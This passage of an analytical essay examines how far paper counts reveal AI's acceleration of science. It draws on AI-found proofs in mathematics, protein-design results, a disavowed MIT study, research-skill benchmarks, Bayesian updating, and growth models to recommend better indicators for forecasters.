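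The papers without code need human readers, and the three that OpenAI withdrew were among them. One sign error had ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Three withdrawals in 722 is 0.4 per cent, but the true error rate could be higher because specialists need much longer than a day to read hundreds of difficult papers.

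Only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so nobody outside OpenAI can see how the model reached most of its results. This makes it harder to judge how much help the model needed, or whether it would do as well on problems that OpenAI did not choose, but it does not affect whether a proof is right.

The same tools can improve papers that people write. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results in Lean. If many do so, mathematics could become more reliable without any increase in the number of papers.

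Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power and human effort. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Xena's author could not run until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. For some complicated statements, a person must also read thousands of lines of definitions to know what the computer has proved. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but warn that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

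### Two results that outweigh thousands of papers

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the main working assumptions of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, and the task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but the time these took still grew exponentially. The hypothesis said that it always must, so that for some constant c greater than 1, every method needs at least about

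cⁿ steps

on the hardest puzzles. Anthropic posted a separate refutation, whose title, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), states the result. The notation o(n) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than n. If a method took 2^√n steps, for example, going from 100 variables to 400 would multiply the work by about a thousand (2²⁰/2¹⁰). With 2ⁿ steps, it would multiply the work by 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. The example only shows what slower growth means, and a method can satisfy the definition and still be too slow to use.

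Many earlier papers had built on the hypothesis or a stronger version of it. In *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)* (2015), Backurs and Indyk studied how quickly a computer can count the changes needed to turn one string of letters into another, as biologists do to compare DNA. The obvious method takes about n² steps for strings of length n. They proved that no method can be substantially faster unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. SETH is false, because it implies the weaker hypothesis that AI has refuted. Their theorem is still correct, but it is no longer a reason to think that a much faster method is impossible.

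The same has happened to many other results of the form "this problem is hard if the hypothesis is true". No paper count fell as a result. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, so counts probably rose a little. Researchers had for years published papers that rested on a false assumption, and they learned more from discovering that it was false than from most of those papers.

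AI did most of the decisive work. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's version came with a proof checked in Lean, so readers do not have to rely on either company's claim that the result is correct.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had the opposite effect on earlier work. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a standard estimate of it. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small x

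|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / 8π.

There are about 1.5 × 10²⁸ primes up to 10³⁰, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 3 × 10¹⁵, or under one part in a trillion.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the code runs, that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, which guards against a flaw in Lean itself.

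Alpöge's code also proves a generalised form of the hypothesis. Number theorists had long published theorems that assume one form or the other, and those theorems now hold without the assumption. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised hypothesis was true. This single proof has made many older papers more valuable, but the number of papers published in 2026 does not measure that gain.

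Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the claimed proof came with no paper, only the code and a four-page note on Alpöge's website. arXiv's totals would therefore have shown nothing unusual the day it was released.

AI's contribution is harder to separate from the person's here. According to Alpöge's account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This was a collaboration, unlike the results OpenAI obtained from single prompts. We can't tell from this how long Alpöge would have needed without Claude, but mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

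### Proofs that nobody has yet understood

People can now rely on the Riemann hypothesis, but they cannot yet follow why it is true. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files of Lean code, and they finished in a day without errors. He is also writing a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements but does not prove any of them outright, so readers who want those proofs still have to turn to the code.

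Such a proof already counts as progress under the definition used here, but a philosopher who equates progress with understanding might count most of the progress only when someone explains the ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, takes a similar view of OpenAI's October results. He knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 could do many new things with them, some of them practical.

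That will take time. If a specialist needed a month to absorb the work on one problem, all 372 would take 31 years of specialists' time. A few hundred mathematicians could divide the work and finish within weeks, but other results would keep arriving. OpenAI plans to fund workshops on the major results. Aaronson also mentions the option, which he does not favour, of leaving the understanding to AI as well. People's reading time would then matter less to the pace of discovery, though it would still limit what people know.

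### Laboratory science

These results come from the kind of field where Benjamin Jones expected AI to help most. Hao and colleagues suggested that AI methods draw scientists towards problems with plentiful data. Scientists may also be drawn towards problems whose answers are easy to check, unlike laboratory problems, which have to be answered by experiment.

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models can design proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

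A rate of 11 per cent would be useless for published theorems, but it is quite good for proteins. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory that tests n of them finds at least one that works with probability

1 − 0.89ⁿ.

With 26 designs, the chance that at least one works is 95 per cent. If the model's success rate doubled, 13 designs would be enough. Real rates vary between targets, so a hard target might need hundreds. The laboratory has to make and test every design, because the model cannot predict which ones will work.

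Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine. The protein must reach the right tissue, do something useful there and cause no serious harm, and only trials in people can show whether it does. The trade association BIO found in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) that drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval, and that only 7.9 per cent of those that entered trials were approved. If design and early testing took another three years, doing them instantly would cut the total from 13.5 years to 10.5, or by 22 per cent.

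AI could do more for medicine by choosing better drug candidates. If it raised the success rate in trials from 7.9 to 15.8 per cent, the same number of trials would yield twice as many approved drugs, even if each trial took as long as it does now. The protein result does not show that AI can do this, since a protein that binds well in a dish may still fail in patients for other reasons. Only trials can provide that evidence, and their results are several years away.

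### The materials study that MIT disavowed

In late 2024, economists thought they had much better evidence about AI in the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described 1,018 scientists at a large American company. The company had supposedly given them an AI tool for designing materials, with teams receiving it in random order so that comparing early and late teams would reveal its effect. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and that new product prototypes rose by 17 per cent.

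The study seemed to answer most of the objections to paper counts. It measured materials and products instead of papers, and random timing would have ruled out the possibility that the most productive scientists adopted the tool first. Acemoglu and David Autor, another prominent MIT economist, praised it, and newspapers covered it widely before any journal had accepted it.

In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. It did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy rules. Acemoglu and Autor said nobody should rely on the findings.

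The study is therefore unreliable, and its figures are not evidence for or against AI in materials science. The case mainly shows the risk of relying on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. The paper did not name the company, so readers could not ask it whether the experiment had taken place, and they judged the study by its design and its plausible results. Nobody could check the results for the 1,018 scientists the way anyone can rerun the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis.

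### Tests of research skill

Finished results show what AI can achieve at its best, often after many attempts. Researchers have also tested how well it does particular research tasks. Three such tests appeared in October and November 2026, with mixed results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent carried out the experiments for everyone, so programming skill could not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared models with the best human attempt at each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, so it needed about 43 per cent as much computing to get equally far.

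Choosing experiments well matters more to the pace of research than drafting does, because it reduces the number of experiments needed. The invented enzyme laboratory, for example, might find the answer in 10 trials instead of 23.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a tenfold improvement over ten months. The trend implies that the best model at the start was about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts, so models overtook the experts during 2026.

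However, there were only eight tasks, all from AI research, where experiments run on computers and a model may have read thousands of similar studies. Chemistry experiments, by contrast, can fail because equipment breaks or samples spoil. The experts may also have put less effort into a test than they would into their own research. The result is strong evidence that AI can help AI researchers use less computing, but weaker evidence about other sciences.

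For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

As a rough calculation, if the earlier pace was 1, the new pace is 2. If AI's help explains more than half of the increase but not more than all of it, the pace without AI would now be between 1 and 1.5. AI would therefore have made progress between 1.33 and 2 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of what AI adds to research across a whole organisation. It doesn't rely on counting papers, and a company that keeps its best methods secret can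 double its pace without publishing anything.

But readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. The assessment is still much more credible than a company's statement about itself, because METR saw that evidence and Anthropic did not write the conclusions. Outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's help from other causes, such as more computing power or more staff. The estimate also covers only tasks with exact criteria for success, and progress on vaguer work may be slower.

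In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, tested six recent models on less clearly defined tasks from Epoch's own research and operations. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

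A model can average 82 per cent without fully completing any task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82 per cent chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 14 per cent of the time (0.82¹⁰). The models may still be useful to Epoch, since an employee who repairs such a draft may save hours. But a person has to check the work, and finding the errors can take longer than correcting them.

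On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses would do little harm in a search for a proof, because Lean rejects a bad attempt and the model can try again, but they would matter a great deal in a paper on an open-ended question, where only the author can reject a bad attempt. A researcher who relied on such a model could produce many competent manuscripts without learning which contained anything important.

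Epoch's test also has limits. It uses one organisation's tasks, and the graders know what their own work usually looks like, so they may mark down good but unfamiliar answers. Judging whether an answer is "as good as our employees" also doesn't show how close a model came to that standard. But the test also required models to decide what was worth reporting, and they did worst at this. The other two studies mostly leave this out, since Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks began with a research problem that someone had already chosen, and METR's estimate concerns tasks with a clear definition of success.

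## Using paper counts in forecasts of scientific acceleration

Direct tests of AI's research ability are still rare and cover few fields, while new paper counts come out every month. Forecasters who want a recent figure will probably keep using the counts, so they need to know how much a surge in papers should change their forecasts.

### A surge under two hypotheses

Suppose a forecaster is weighing two hypotheses about a field. Under the research hypothesis, AI makes writing cheaper and also speeds up the research itself. Under the writing hypothesis, AI only makes writing cheaper, and authors respond by splitting their studies and writing up scraps. She starts by giving the research hypothesis a probability p. After an observation, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

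p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × w),

where r is the probability of that observation under the research hypothesis and w its probability under the writing hypothesis.

These numbers are invented. Suppose a surge in papers has a probability of 0.9 under the research hypothesis and 0.8 under the writing hypothesis. If a forecaster initially gives the research hypothesis a 50 per cent chance, the surge should raise that only to 53 per cent (0.45/0.85). If she instead sees a jump in new results that outsiders have checked, with a probability of 0.6 under the research hypothesis and 0.1 under the writing hypothesis, her estimate should rise to 86 per cent (0.30/0.35).

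| Starting probability of the research hypothesis | After a surge in papers | After a jump in checked results |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 60% |
| 50% | 53% | 86% |
| 80% | 82% | 96% |

The surge in paper counts should hardly change a forecast, because it was likely whether or not AI was speeding up research. The jump in checked results was less likely than the surge even if AI is speeding up research, since many fields have no quick way to check a result. But the jump is stronger evidence of acceleration, because making papers easier to write would seldom produce it.

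However, if mathematicians used AI to verify a backlog of old theorems, the number of checked results would jump without any new discoveries. A forecaster who counted those theorems might have to raise w from 0.1 to 0.3, and the jump would then raise her estimate only to 67 per cent. She should count only results that are both new and correct.

Twelve record months in a row are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because if easier writing caused the first record, it would probably cause the next eleven too. Someone who treated them as twelve separate pieces of evidence would wrongly go from 50 to 80 per cent, because 1.125 (0.9/0.8) to the twelfth power is about 4. Surges on arXiv, SSRN and bioRxiv in the same year likewise add little to one another.

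With the same invented numbers, a missing surge would be more informative than a surge. Its probability would be 0.1 under the research hypothesis and 0.2 under the writing hypothesis, so it would lower the forecaster's probability for the research hypothesis from 50 to 33 per cent. This works only if new research reaches the sites she counts, but OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts never went to arXiv.

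A very large surge deserves more attention than a small one. Faster drafting could hardly add more than 30 per cent to output if each paper contained as much research as before, so a much larger rise needs another explanation. But a fall in the amount of research per paper could explain a rise of almost any size. To check for such a fall, specialists could read a random sample of papers from before and after the surge and record what each one adds. Suppose they would have a 0.7 probability of finding no decline if AI is accelerating science, and 0.2 if it is not. Finding no decline would then move the forecaster from 50 to 78 per cent. She would therefore learn far more from their reading of a few hundred papers than from a count of another 40,000.

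A forecaster should make a separate estimate for each field. In mathematics, AI has already produced proofs of important open problems, so the remaining uncertainty is how much faster the field will move. In clinical medicine, AI may be speeding up little besides the writing of papers.

### From research input to new ideas

Even a forecaster who is sure that AI speeds up research has to estimate by how much. Economists often use the equation

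dA/dt = a × S^λ × A^φ,

in which

- A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually infer from the level of technology, and dA/dt is the flow of new ideas.
- S is research input, the effective amount of research effort, including any that AI supplies.
- a is a constant for how productive that effort is, apart from the other terms.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the flow of ideas. If λ is lower, it produces less than twice, because some people make the same discovery.
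- φ (phi) is the effect of past ideas. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make new ones easier. A negative φ means that they make new ones harder, perhaps because people found the easy ones first.

Bloom and colleagues mostly assume that λ is 1, try 0.75 as a check, and report no consensus on the right value. They expect more duplication when research effort rises suddenly than when it grows over decades. This supports using a value below 1 for AI, which can add a lot of effort within a year. Copies of the same model may also duplicate each other's ideas more often than different people would.

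Over a year or two, A barely changes, so the flow of new ideas is roughly proportional to S^λ. If language models raise adopters' output by 36 per cent, as the original arXiv estimate suggests, and each additional paper contains as much research as the others, research input also rises by 36 per cent. With λ at 0.75, the flow of ideas then rises by 26 per cent (1.36^0.75 = 1.26). The corrected estimates of 7 to 25 per cent would give 5 to 18 per cent more ideas.

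The increase is smaller still if AI only saves writing time. If writing is a fifth of the work and becomes twice as fast, research input rises by 11 per cent and the flow of ideas by 8 per cent (1.11^0.75 = 1.08).

These figures are for the case where every researcher adopts the tools. If adopters do only half of the research and each supplies 36 per cent more input, total input rises by 18 per cent.

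| Adopters' share of research | More ideas if adopters supply 11% more input | More ideas if adopters supply 36% more input |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 4% | 13% |
| 90% | 7% | 23% |
| 100% | 8% | 26% |

The share of scientists who have adopted AI should be weighted by how much research they do, since a few large laboratories may do most of the work in a field. It should also account for how they use AI. Most biomedical papers now show signs of AI-assisted writing, but many researchers may have used AI only to correct their English. In a model by Agrawal and colleagues, better AI raises scientific productivity more when a larger share of scientists know how to use it.

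How long the gain lasts depends on φ. Charles Jones (2022) estimates in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that φ is about −2 for the US economy if λ is 1. Suppose that, with those values, technology is improving by 1 per cent a year when research input rises permanently by 36 per cent. Technology at first improves by 1.36 per cent a year, but half of the extra growth disappears within about 18 years as ideas become harder to find. In the long run, technology again improves by 1 per cent a year and is 11 per cent more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

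Agrawal and colleagues set φ at 1 instead. If nothing else changed, growth would stay at 1.36 per cent forever, and after a century technology would be 43 per cent more advanced than without the extra research. The long decline in research productivity fits Jones's estimate better for the economy as a whole, but φ varies widely between technologies. His estimates imply a φ of about 0.8 for computer chips and −5 to −6 for corn and soybeans. At those values, a permanent 36 per cent rise in research input would eventually make chips nearly five times as dense as they would otherwise be, but raise crop yields by only about 5 per cent.

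A forecast of scientific acceleration therefore depends on several quantities that paper counts don't measure, including duplication and how quickly a field uses up its easy ideas. A count may give a rough upper limit on the rise in S from people's own work, provided that papers have not become more substantial.

### What published forecasts use

Published forecasts of AI's effect on science range from almost no effect to a century of progress in biology within a decade. In 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the boldest forecast in the table.

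| Forecast | Prediction | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of very powerful AI | Expected abilities of future AI |
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity rises by at most 0.55 or 0.66% in ten years | Tasks that AI takes over in the ordinary economy |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output is 4% above its earlier trend after 20 years and 19% after 40 | Historical data on industries and automation |
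| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI could slow science down (no figure) | Paper counts, measures of progress, and errors in published work |

None of the four treats rising paper counts as evidence of faster progress. Kapoor and Narayanan use the counts to argue the opposite, since their production-progress paradox depends on the number of papers growing faster than progress.

Amodei's forecast implies that biology would move 5 to 20 times as fast. With λ at 0.75, that would take 9 to 54 times as much research input, and more if ideas became harder to find. The gains in adopter studies are much smaller, so the forecast depends on AI doing most of the research, which those studies did not examine. Agrawal and colleagues point out that heads of AI companies may be too optimistic and that bold forecasts help them raise money. This is a reason to want other evidence for the forecast, but it does not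 show that it is wrong.

Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth leaves out any effect on how scientists work, so it is not evidence that AI will do little for science. The estimate is also disputed for the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year.

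Jones and Tonetti's forecast depends on how quickly machines have taken over tasks. No official statistics record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify the tasks, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its later productivity growth. If the tool misidentified which tasks machines took over and when, the forecast would be wrong too.

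Other economists and AI researchers have modelled what happens if AI automates research, including research on AI. Jones and Tonetti cite seven such works from 2020 to 2025 that raise the possibility of explosive growth. A simple version of the argument follows from the growth equation. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that better technology increases the supply of AI researchers in proportion, so S grows in step with A. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to

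A^(λ + φ − 1).

Each advance speeds up the next if λ + φ is greater than 1, and growth slows down if it is less than 1. If λ is 1, Jones's estimate for chips puts λ + φ at 1.8, which implies acceleration, and his estimate for the US economy puts it at −1, which implies a slowdown. Much of the disagreement is therefore about two questions that more papers about AI would not settle: whether AI research resembles chip design or the economy as a whole, and whether AI can do all of that research.

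Economists sometimes use paper counts to measure research effort rather than progress. Bloom and colleagues wanted to compare medical progress with the research behind it, but could not easily find spending on each disease, so they counted publications. Between 1975 and 2006, the number of papers on cancer rose 3.5-fold and the number reporting clinical trials rose 14-fold. For each trial paper, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006.

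In that calculation, research productivity falls if the number of papers rises but the years of life gained do not. Easier writing would now distort the result. If authors published 40 per cent more papers from the same research, and patients gained as many years of life as before, the productivity of cancer research would appear to fall by 29 per cent (1/1.4 = 0.71). Paper counts used to be a tolerable measure of effort because each paper took a fairly steady amount of work, but language models have also made them less reliable for that purpose.

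Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about AI also has support that does not depend on counting papers. In *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, they describe a review that found serious errors in more than 600 machine-learning-based papers from 30 fields. One common mistake was to test a model on data used to train it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Researchers who build on such errors waste their effort. But the review covers flawed papers, not a random sample, so it provides little evidence of how often careful use of AI helps. Kapoor and Narayanan also want the government to fund research on which uses of AI speed up discovery and which only speed up production.

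### The risk of expecting too little

The weakness of paper counts as evidence is no reason to doubt what AI can do. If a forecaster raises her probability of scientific acceleration from 50 to 53 per cent because of a surge in papers, then learns that the surge came from splitting single studies into several papers, she should return to about 50. To go much below that, she would need evidence against AI's research ability, and recent evidence supports that ability.

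Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
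|---|---|---|
| Todd's, for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's, for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters', for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

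Todd had been more optimistic than most about both benchmarks. He had also given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027. He thinks he went wrong partly because he gave too little weight to a faster trend that began in 2024.

Forecasters did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7. The forecasts were 60 per cent for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 62 per cent for the cybersecurity test Cybench, and the results were 72.6 and 82. So "almost everyone" is too strong, at least for forecasts of about a year. But the clear misses were all too low, and Todd's examples suggest that the errors grow over longer periods.

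Todd's scoring mostly covers what AI can do in tests. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Blekhman compares this with the 1980s, when companies spent heavily on computers and economists could find no gain in productivity. The gain arrived more than a decade later, after companies had reorganised their work. In science, too, AI's abilities may improve long before laboratories, ethics committees and hospitals can make full use of them. A forecaster who underestimated those abilities might still have been right about how fast medicine would advance.

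Todd also offers a rule of thumb that what company leaders predict for the next six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. If Amodei's forecast slipped by the same proportion, 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take 5 to 30 years instead of 5 to 10. Even the slowest case, 50 years of progress in 30, would be about 1.7 times the usual pace. Applying a rule about AI products to medicine is risky because medical progress depends on trials in people, but the example shows that a forecast can be much too optimistic and still imply a large acceleration.

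Studies of adopters carry a similar risk. Kusumegi and colleagues' data predate today's software agents, so they cannot set an upper limit on what agents do for research in 2026.

A small early effect can also grow quickly. Suppose AI added 1 per cent to research input in 2024 and its contribution doubled every year. It would add 4 per cent in 2026, 16 per cent in 2028 and 64 per cent in 2030. A study with a margin of error of 5 points would miss the effect in 2024, and probably in 2026. Nobody knows whether the contribution is doubling every year, but some of the underlying abilities have grown faster than that. In *TasteVal*, models' efficiency at choosing AI experiments doubled about every three months. A forecaster should therefore use the adopter studies as evidence about early chatbots and look for newer evidence about agents.

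### Indicators worth tracking

A useful indicator should be much more likely to rise if AI speeds up research than if AI only makes writing easier. It should also respond quickly and be hard to manipulate. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Indicator | What a rise would show | Delay | How people could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | Researchers are writing more | Days | Splitting studies, posting unfinished work |
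| Problems solved from a list fixed in advance | People or AI are finding new answers faster | Weeks in mathematics, years in laboratory science | Listing easy problems, hiding failed attempts |
| Progress on a fixed research task with AI, compared with progress without it | AI is making that kind of research more productive | Months | Choosing tasks that suit AI, training models on them |
| Share of findings that hold up when others repeat the work | Published results are becoming more reliable | One to three years | Repeating only the safest studies |
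| Use of new methods and data by unconnected groups | Other people can build on the results | Two to five years | Exchanging citations, using software to inflate downloads |
| Improvement in chips, crops or other technologies per researcher | Research is becoming more productive | Five to ten years | Moving research spending to another category |
| Useful new drugs and years of life saved | Medicine is improving faster | Ten years or more | Developing minor variants, loosening approval standards |

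The fixed list of problems is probably the best indicator for the near future. Specialists would choose the problems before anyone tried them and publish every attempt, including failures. Solving 50 out of 100 listed problems would be much stronger evidence of progress than announcing 50 successes from an unknown number of attempts. The list would need replacing often, because AI companies could concentrate on it once it became well known, and success on it would then overstate progress elsewhere.

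Laboratories could run a similar test of AI's choice of experiments. A commenter on Blekhman's essay noted that AI systems can now rank many more drug candidates than laboratories can test, and suggested including two or three lower-ranked candidates in each round of testing. If 30 per cent of the highly ranked candidates work and 10 per cent of the others do, the ranking has helped the laboratory avoid many failed experiments. If 20 per cent of both groups work, the ranking has not helped, however sensible the reasons for it sounded. Each round would include only a few lower-ranked candidates, so laboratories would have to combine results from many rounds.

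Some tests check whether AI can produce a new idea at all. Oettl mentions one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Oettl said in April that AI could not yet do this. The test would produce a result quickly, but developers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data. A single success also might not mean the model could do the same in other fields.

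Forecasters can also track the quantities in Benjamin Jones's model, starting with the share of research tasks that AI performs. Annual surveys of how researchers spend their time could measure that share. They could also show whether researchers use the hours they save on writing to do more experiments, which paper counts cannot measure.

Slow indicators, such as drug approvals and years of life saved, also have flaws. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year showed little trend from 1970 to 2015, although research effort rose ninefold. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes, so a count of approvals, like a count of papers, gives every item equal weight regardless of its value. Years of life saved are a better measure, but they also depend on smoking, diet and access to doctors. Because trials take so long,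 approvals in 2028 will mostly reflect drugs discovered before today's AI existed.

Before looking at any of these figures, a forecaster should write down how likely each result would be under each hypothesis. Someone who has already seen a surge can easily find reasons to think they expected it.

Anyone who continues to track paper counts must also watch for changes in submission rules. Suppose 9,000 people each submit one paper a month to a site and another 1,000 each submit six, for a total of 15,000. The site then limits everyone to two a month. The total falls to 11,000, a drop of 27 per cent, although nobody is doing less research. If the busiest 1,000 people later write twelve papers a month each, the total stays at 11,000 despite the increase.

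arXiv's cap created a possible break of this kind in October 2026. The daily rate barely rose that month, which could mean that growth in writing had slowed or that the cap had held it back, and the total alone cannot show which. A cap can also change the papers themselves. Authors may combine two thin studies into one, ask a co-author to submit the next paper, or post it on another site. Some of the missing papers then turn up elsewhere, and others become sections of longer papers.

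The simplest precaution is to treat the months before and after a cap as separate series rather than fit one trend through both. Sites could also publish the number of different people who submit each month and the share who reach the limit. If that share rose from 5 to 15 per cent while the total stayed flat, people would probably be writing more than the total showed. Forecasters who combine several sites should match titles and authors to count each paper only once. They should also split the series when other rules change, including ICLR's limits on authors and the decision by PLOS and Frontiers to stop considering studies based only on NHANES. After that decision, a fall in the number of NHANES papers would not show that researchers had lost interest in the survey or that AI had stopped producing formulaic work.
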